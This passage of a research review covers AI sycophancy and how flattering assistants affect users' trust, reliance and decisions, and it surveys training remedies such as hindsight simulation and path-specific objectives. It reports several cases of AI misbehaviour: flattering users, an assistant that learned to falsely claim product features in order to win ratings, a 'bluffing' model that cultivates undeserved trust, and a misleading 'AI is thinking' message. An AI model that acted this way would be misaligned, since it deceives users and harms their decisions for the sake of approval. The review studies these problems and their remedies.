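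Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

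| Effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a 1–7 scale | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
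| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, sycophantic replies made people about 25% more convinced that they were right, 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more inclined to return to the assistant. People also rated these replies higher and trusted them more, as the formal models assume.

The next link, from trust to reliance, looks weaker. Participants who thought a human had written the reply trusted its integrity 1.09 points more than those who thought an AI had, a bigger difference than sycophancy made. But whether they thought the author was a human or an AI had no significant effect on whether they believed they were right or wanted to make amends. Apparently, an adviser can still sway people who distrust it. In the robot models, by contrast, lower trust makes people more likely to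 intervene or ignore advice.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking criticism. It is also hard to say how many participants reached a wrong answer. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides a benchmark, so siding with the flattering reply is something like accepting bad advice. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, so some of the participants who felt vindicated may have been right.

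Cheng and colleagues inferred the "dependence" in their title from participants' ratings of how likely they were to return with similar questions. Participants gave these ratings right after reading one reply or having one conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see whether they returned.

### Agreement that left choices less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied choices instead of attitudes and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decision problems, most with real money at stake. The problems included dividing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and choosing how much to invest in shares. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chose immediately or chatted with an AI for about three minutes before choosing.

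The baseline chatbot had a prompt designed to imitate products such as ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Both used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. Even the baseline was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

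Conlon and Schwardmann call a chatbot polarising if it pushes people who lean in opposite directions further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version reduced it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Yet 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

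One possible explanation is that people learn from the arguments on the other side. Someone who leans towards investing heavily has probably thought less about the reasons not to, so a few opposing arguments can outweigh many familiar ones. On problems with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the baseline chatbot than without a chat. The results don't fit the idea that people recoil from flattery, because more flattery would then have narrowed the gap further. Extra thinking time doesn't explain them well either, since the effect was no larger on problems that people thought about for longer.

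The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less than the baseline did, but raised participants' certainty more. The difference in errors was not always statistically significant, but we would expect this pattern if sycophancy made reliance less calibrated.

People can over-rely on advice even if their errors shrink on average, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not report how often participants followed wrong advice. On questions of taste or morals, there is also no reason to think that people are better off because their choices became more alike.

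### Whether people want more flattery

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been. They also chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the choice would take effect for 1% of them. The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment on five-point scales, and participants chose it again 1.5 percentage points less often. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but none supports the idea that people want as much flattery as they can get. The underlying model affected participants' choices more. They chose GPT-5.2 again about 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o.

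Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. The researchers suggest that companies may have already settled on the amount of agreement that users like. Training on ratings could produce this result by raising sycophancy only to the level users prefer, which could still be too high for good decisions.

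*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found a clear preference for a sycophantic chatbot over less agreeable ones. In the study, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that the one they chose understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

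The two results are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with neutral and critical ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. Cheng and colleagues made the starkest comparison, between approval and disapproval, and found that people preferred approval.

### How much weight people give to advice

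LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, where Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are working on a more direct measure of reliance. They define reliance as the weight a person gives to an AI's answer when forming a final judgement. They also distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer away from the facts and towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, in which it flatters or reassures the user whatever the answer.

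The project has three stages: measuring both kinds of sycophancy in leading models, testing how far different levels shift people's opinions, and finding out whether people's decisions get better or worse. The researchers also plan to account for people's initial confidence and how much of the sycophancy they notice. LaMontagne's article gives no results, and a search in October 2026 found no paper from the project.

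A common formula for the weight a person gives to advice is

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it completely. A made-up example shows why the distinction between numerical and verbal sycophancy matters. Suppose the right answer is 60, the user first guesses 40, and flattery raises the weight they give to the advice from 0.3 to 0.6.

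| Reply | Advice | Weight | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 60 | 0.3 | 46 |
| Correct and flattering | 60 | 0.6 | 52 |
| Shaded towards the user's guess and flattering | 50 | 0.6 | 46 |
| Wrong and blunt | 20 | 0.3 | 34 |
| Wrong and flattering | 20 | 0.6 | 28 |

Flattery brings the user closer to the truth when the advice is correct and takes them further from it when the advice is wrong. If the assistant also shades the number, the user ends up no better off than with the blunt reply. This example assumes that flattery increases the weight people give to advice, which the MIT project could test.

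The evidence so far is mixed on whether pleasing people gives an assistant more influence over them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did. They also describe an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes to self-driving cars, in which an AI that agreed with people without flattering them gained their trust but hardly changed their attitudes. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of human and AI advisers also found a change in trust with little sign of a change in influence.

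The distinction also helps explain why sycophancy looks more harmful in quarrels than in economic decisions. A chatbot discussing an investment can add facts and considerations the user has missed, and the baseline chatbot did so even while it mostly agreed. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so the most useful thing it can add is often the other person's likely view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to include this. People may also care more about being right in a quarrel than on a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects where identity or self-image is at stake.

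Wen and colleagues still provide the most direct figures on acceptance of wrong answers. Their evaluators accepted more wrong answers from models trained to win approval, though critics dispute whether ordinary training would have this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite *Invisible saboteurs* by Bo and colleagues (2026), which is about how sycophantic models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks.

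### Weeks instead of minutes

The conversations in the experiments described so far lasted minutes. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. Three randomised trials have followed people for three or four weeks.

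Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants had either 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no conversations. Many topics involved something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that the assistant's approval could do harm.

Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the trial. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also reported a stronger intention to follow its advice, which was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less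 time with others.

This trial has the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked, and the effects are smaller. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. The outcomes differ from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but this suggests that some of the earlier effect came from criticism making people reconsider rather than flattery making them more stubborn.

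The trial can't show whether people would choose to keep using a sycophantic chatbot, because the sessions were scheduled and participants received a bonus for completing them. Its main results measure what people felt inclined to do, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied an assistant's warmth rather than its agreement with users. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less relationship-seeking, a trait that included humour, simulated emotion and signs of interest in the user. 2,028 British adults each talked with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

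Participants given the relationship-seeking versions reported only 2.7 points more reliance, on a 100-point scale, than those given the relationship-avoiding ones. The topic of conversation mattered more. People assigned to emotional topics reported 8.6 points more reliance than people assigned to politics, and the gap widened over the month. Reliance here meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information, so it included sensible uses.

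To measure behaviour as well as self-reports, Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, which took some extra time. Overall, 44% did so, and the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly on average. Wanting to say goodbye is also quite different from using an assistant again.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring actual use. The 11 researchers, four of whom work at OpenAI, required 981 participants to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks and recorded how long they spent. People who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for those who talked to a neutral voice and 6.16 for those who talked to a more emotionally engaging one.

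In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the chatbot for longer were more dependent on it. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the voice itself affected how long people talked. People who said they trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. But Fang and colleagues didn't vary trust, and they measured it at the end, when dependence could already have made people more trusting. They also didn't vary sycophancy or check the chatbot's answers.

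Companies have better data on whether people come back to an assistant than on whether they trust or rely on it. In Chai's live tests, people returned more often to chatbots tuned for engagement, and OpenAI employees described a similar result for the flattering GPT-4o update. Neither account includes data on trust or on how many wrong answers users accepted.

### Whether attachment raises later ratings

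Training on ratings favours building trust only if trust also raises later ratings. The longer trials test this indirectly, because participants rated the chatbots after every session.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people initially rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had grown fonder of the colder versions. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ between the two groups at any stage. Sadness at the end of conversations increased, and did so faster with the relationship-seeking versions, so people became more attached to these versions even as they found them less engaging. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, but their other session ratings stayed flat or fell slightly.

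This suggests that the value of future trust in the bluffing model, v, could be small or even negative when an assistant's warmth makes people attached to it. Optimising for ratings over a month would then favour warmth less than optimising for ratings of the first conversation alone. But attachment differs from trust in an assistant's accuracy, and neither trial tested whether people who trusted the assistant more overlooked more of its errors. In the version of the model where trust replaces checking, trust raises ratings because people overlook errors.

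Kirk and colleagues also found that attachment and reported reliance were highest with moderately warm versions, which people found most appealing. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level of warmth. If they are right, a company that tuned warmth to maximise ratings could maximise attachment without trying to.

Rewarding return visits could have a different effect from rewarding ratings. After a month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of all participants as liking the AI less over time while becoming sadder to leave it. That is below the roughly 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, but relationship-seeking versions added about one such person for every 23 users. Training on ratings would penalise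 the assistant for these users' declining enjoyment, while training on retention would reward it if they kept coming back.

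## Training objectives aimed at calibrated reliance

Ratings and return visits can both rise while users accept more wrong answers. The remedies mentioned so far, such as penalising agreement, filtering training conversations, rewarding trust or giving other rewards more weight, don't measure reliance either. A developer who wants people to rely on an assistant only when it is right needs a way to score whether they do, and a training signal that raises the score.

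### Measuring calibrated reliance

The score measures how often users accept correct answers and how often they reject incorrect ones. Researchers usually ask people for their own answer, show them the assistant's, and then ask for a final answer. Without the first answer, someone who already agreed with the assistant would look as if they had relied on it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps.

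In a hypothetical example, a user's first answer differs from the assistant's on 100 two-option questions. The assistant is right on 60 and the user on 40. One version of the assistant sounds equally sure every time, and the other says when it is unsure. Users rate both versions equally before they learn the correct answers.

| | Always confident | Says when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a thumbs up | 70% | 70% |
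| Right answers accepted | 48 of 60 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 8 of 40 (20%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Right final decisions | 56 | 84 |

Training on these ratings would have no reason to prefer either version, although users of the candid one make 28 more right decisions.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, add the share of wrong answers that users accept to the share of right answers that they reject. The confident version scores 80% + 20% = 100%, and the candid one 25% + 10% = 35%. Anyone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often scores 100%, whether they accept nearly everything or almost nothing. Raising or lowering trust in all answers equally therefore can't improve the score, which improves only if people get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

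Developers don't have to weight over-reliance and under-reliance equally. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company making an assistant for doctors may worry more about over-reliance. But if a developer counted only over-reliance, an assistant could get a perfect score by being so unconvincing that nobody accepts anything it says.

### Rating after the consequences

Most developers can't collect first and final answers from their users, but they can change when they collect ratings. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the rater see the outcome before rating. Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens next.

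When people rate a reply immediately, they have to guess what will come of it, and the reply can influence that guess. Hindsight simulation replaces the guess:

immediate rating ≈ average benefit over the outcomes that the user expects after the conversation

hindsight rating ≈ average benefit over outcomes drawn from a separate simulator

The simulator works out the consequences of an action without access to the assistant's claims. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the user may buy it, but the simulated television still lacks 8K. In the bluffing model, simulating consequences this way raises the share of errors that users find before rating. If the simulator has access to the facts, it can also expose errors that real users would never discover, such as the booking tool's failure.

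Liang and colleagues tested this with assistants that advised simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shop, the assistant could see the features of three products, but the user could not. A user who bought nothing got a benefit of 0, and one who bought a product without the feature they needed got −1. For a user who bought a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The team trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons in which a larger language model played the user and picked the better of two services.

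The results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, trained with reinforcement learning in the shop were:

| Training signal | Satisfaction of simulated users (−1 to 1) | Benefit to simulated users (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after outcomes from a 70-billion-parameter simulator | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Ratings after outcomes from the small model itself | 0.49 | +0.12 |

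An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of simulated users bought a product without the feature they needed. The assistant trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

The simulated users may have been unusually gullible, so Liang and colleagues also tested versions of the newer Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned one of two assistants about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

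| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

Much as in the invented example above, the two assistants earned almost the same immediate ratings but had very different effects on their users. The study measured the quality of purchases rather than how often people accepted right and wrong statements, but buying a product because of a false claim is a clear case of over-reliance. However, the purchases were imaginary, and the assistants gave prepared answers to a few fixed questions.

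Liang and colleagues also used standard tests to compare the two kinds of model on other topics. The model trained on hindsight ratings made fewer factual errors than the original (average accuracy was 50%, against 44%) but was only slightly less sycophantic.

### When the simulated consequences are wrong

The small simulator predicted outcomes less accurately than the large one, yet training with it turned a large loss for users into a small benefit. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence them.

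This stops the assistant from making the simulator more optimistic, but the assistant can still steer users towards choices about which the simulator is already too optimistic. Suppose a phone has a 40% chance of suiting a user, but the simulator puts the chance at 70%. If a suitable phone is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, buying is worth −0.2 on average, but the simulator puts it at +0.4. Training would then reward the assistant for getting the user to buy the phone, even by making a false claim. The shop was probably a weak test of this, because a product there either has a feature or lacks it. A simulator could be consistently wrong in far more ways when predicting how a friend will react to an angry message.

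Some consequences also arrive after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove that showing the rater N steps of consequences leaves an error of at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. It therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what users want, as in the earlier example of Alice's diet.

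A developer could train on real outcomes instead. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for assistants that learn from delayed results such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. It acknowledges that this feedback is sparse and noisy, which makes it hard to tell which reply produced a result. Controlled studies can supply better data, but *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cautions that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations.

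### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason change what the assistant shows to people whose trust is very low or very high, without changing its training. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and reported their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

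People with very high or very low trust in an assistant made worse use of its advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

When trust was below 5, the assistant added a short explanation in support of its answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the controlled experiments, the supporting explanations raised the accuracy of low-trust decisions by 10–19%, and the counter-explanations raised that of high-trust decisions by 8–20% (both probably percentage points). These experiments used a simulated assistant whose accuracy the researchers could set. They then tried both explanations together with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group:

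| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two error rates, low and high trust pooled | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Accuracy of final decisions, low and high trust pooled | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row suggests that people used the explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the explanations didn't just make distrustful people accept more answers and trusting people reject more. A score of 100% means accepting right and wrong answers equally often, so the scores show that the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points. However, high-trust participants still accepted more than 40% of wrong answers.

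Showing everyone the same explanations all the time worked less well, and in the diagnosis task constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. Making high-trust users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, without giving them any new information. A message telling low-trust users that "the AI is thinking" did not help.

All of this depends on knowing how much the user trusts the assistant, which people using a chatbot don't report after every reply. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of each session. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported. When used to detect moments of low or high trust, none scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. An F1 of 0.5 could mean, for example, that half the alarms are false and half the real cases are missed. A chatbot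 developer would probably do worse, because several of these methods relied on knowing the correct answer to every question. If the assistant mistakes a distrustful user for a trusting one, it will give reasons for doubt to someone who already doubts too much.

A fixed threshold, rather than a learned policy, determined when the assistant intervened. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a developer could train such a policy with a reward based on the two error rates, suitably weighted, but they did not try this.

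### The conflict with ratings

An assistant that makes people think harder may get lower ratings as a result. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which get people to think analytically before they accept an AI's recommendation. The study recruited 200 people online, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than showing explanations did, but people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

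A likely reason, according to the article in Communications of the ACM, is that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, as Louise David and colleagues found in an analysis of more than 100 studies. Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so it may help least the users who most need it.

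Training on ratings would tend to remove such prompts, since optimisation can turn even a small gap in ratings into a large change in behaviour. To keep the prompts, a developer has to reward them separately or build them into the product outside the model's control.

The pauses that Srinivasan and Thomason tried support the first half of the finding by Buçinca and colleagues, that slowing people down reduces over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance and accuracy, not how much people liked the pauses. Overall, attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies found that the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it reduced appropriate reliance, and six found no clear effect.

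In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, hindsight training led both simulated users and human participants to make better decisions. The simulated users were much less satisfied, but the human participants gave almost the same immediate ratings. An honest answer about a television takes no more effort to read than a false one, whereas a pause or a list of counter-arguments takes up the user's time. Making an assistant more truthful may therefore conflict less with ratings than having it ask users to check more carefully.

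### Removing the incentive to influence trust

A developer could try to ensure that training never rewards changing a user's trust, rather than trying to reward the right amount of trust. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this approach for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one where designers can't easily say which changes are good and a system can easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. Its examples include a person's political beliefs, and a user's trust in an assistant seems to qualify too.

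They draw a diagram with arrows for cause and effect. The system has an incentive to control trust if a chain of arrows runs from its action through trust to its reward. The path-specific objective ignores the part of the reward that arrives through such a chain:

ordinary objective: average of U(a, Z(a))

path-specific objective: average of U(a, Z(ā))

Here a is the reply being scored, ā is a default reply, Z is the delicate state, in this case the user's trust, and U is the total reward. Z(a) is the trust that would result from reply a. With the path-specific objective, training scores every reply as if trust had developed as it would have after the default reply, so a reply gets no extra reward for building trust.

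In their simplest test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a person blocks the short route unless the agent pushes them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route, because its reward is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does.

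Farquhar and colleagues also applied the objective to the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. This slowed the drift in those interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because even random recommendations change users somewhat in this simulation. Farquhar and colleagues therefore stress that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless, a property they call stability. Trust in an assistant probably isn't stable in this sense, since a confident tone copied from human writing can raise trust even when the assistant has no incentive to raise it.

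In the bluffing model, holding trust at its default would remove the term for future ratings and leave only the immediate advantage of bluffing. The objective would therefore remove the incentive to cultivate undeserved trust, but also the incentive to protect a good reputation. If users find 10% of errors before rating, bluffing still scores higher than flagging, even where they eventually find 90% and a long horizon would have made flagging the better policy. For flagging to score higher, users would still have to find the great majority of errors before they rate.

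An agent with this objective can also exploit a situation it had no incentive to create. In a version of the ice-cream test where the agent sometimes acts at random, it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues often see this flexibility as desirable. But an assistant would likewise exploit a user who already trusts it too much. In the version of the bluffing model where trust replaces checking, trusting users rate bluffs higher than flags, and the path-specific objective would not remove that advantage.

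Developers would also have to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues did not protect users' loyalty to the recommender, because they considered it fine to build loyalty through good service. The same argument could apply to trust that an assistant has earned. Treating all of a user's beliefs as delicate would go too far, because informing people means changing their beliefs. Developers also cannot observe how a user's trust would have changed after different replies, so they would have to estimate it with a simulation of the user.

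### Whether calibrating trust is also steering

An assistant that estimates how much a user trusts it and adjusts its replies to change the user's behaviour sounds much like the manipulative assistants from earlier sections. If a developer trained it on a reliance score, it would meet two of the four criteria that Carroll and colleagues collected, because it would have an incentive to influence the user and would do so systematically. Most users also wouldn't notice. Unlike users of the manipulative assistants, however, they would make better decisions on average.

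Better decisions do not by themselves justify a deceptive method. The robot that dropped bottles on purpose also improved people's reliance, but by misleading them about its abilities. The "thinking" message that Srinivasan and Thomason tried was misleading too, since the assistant did no extra thinking. A forced pause is easier to defend because it gives users more time to judge for themselves and tells them nothing false.

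Adaptive explanations show a distrustful user the case for an answer and a trusting user the case against it, so they are selective even if each one is accurate. The assistant could avoid this by basing its warnings on how uncertain the answer is, so that everyone who asks the same question gets the same warning. This might work less well, since counter-explanations helped most when only trusting users saw them. But Srinivasan and Thomason compared adaptive explanations with constant ones, not with explanations that depend on the answer's uncertainty.

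Telling users that the assistant models their trust would remove much of the objection. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend this, and they reject misrepresenting what the AI believes. It is unclear whether the explanations would still work once users had been told.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer an opt-in mode that aims for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and users could overrule it. This respects people who simply want an answer, but those who trust an assistant too much may see no reason to choose the coach.

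An assistant's tone always has some effect on users' trust. Developers can choose whether training rewards that effect, whether the assistant influences trust only through accurate information, and whether users know about the effect.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust, at least as a general goal. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Accepting the correct advice counts as calibrated reliance, but the advice addressed only distance. Waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

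Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense in what decision theorists call a "small world", where people know their options, the possible outcomes and what they want. In a "large world", people may know none of these, and three assumptions behind calibration fail. Nobody can say whether the advice was correct. The standard for judging it can shift, because the AI may change the user's goals. And the user may have framed the decision badly, which a score based on accepting or rejecting advice can't measure. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI help people work out what they want, what their options are and how to decide, including whether to delegate the decision at all.

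The experiments in this section all used tasks with checkable facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution or which answer to a science question is correct. Advice on a family quarrel can't be checked this way, so a developer couldn't calculate either of the acceptance rates, and a hindsight simulator would have to invent both the consequences and the user's later feelings about them.

Benk and Sokol don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they concede that people have a strong tendency to judge decisions by their results rather than their process. They also don't offer a measure that could replace reliance scores in training. Their objection limits where those scores apply, but most large decisions include smaller factual questions. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may need to know their notice period, and a developer can measure how often people accept a wrong answer about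 it.
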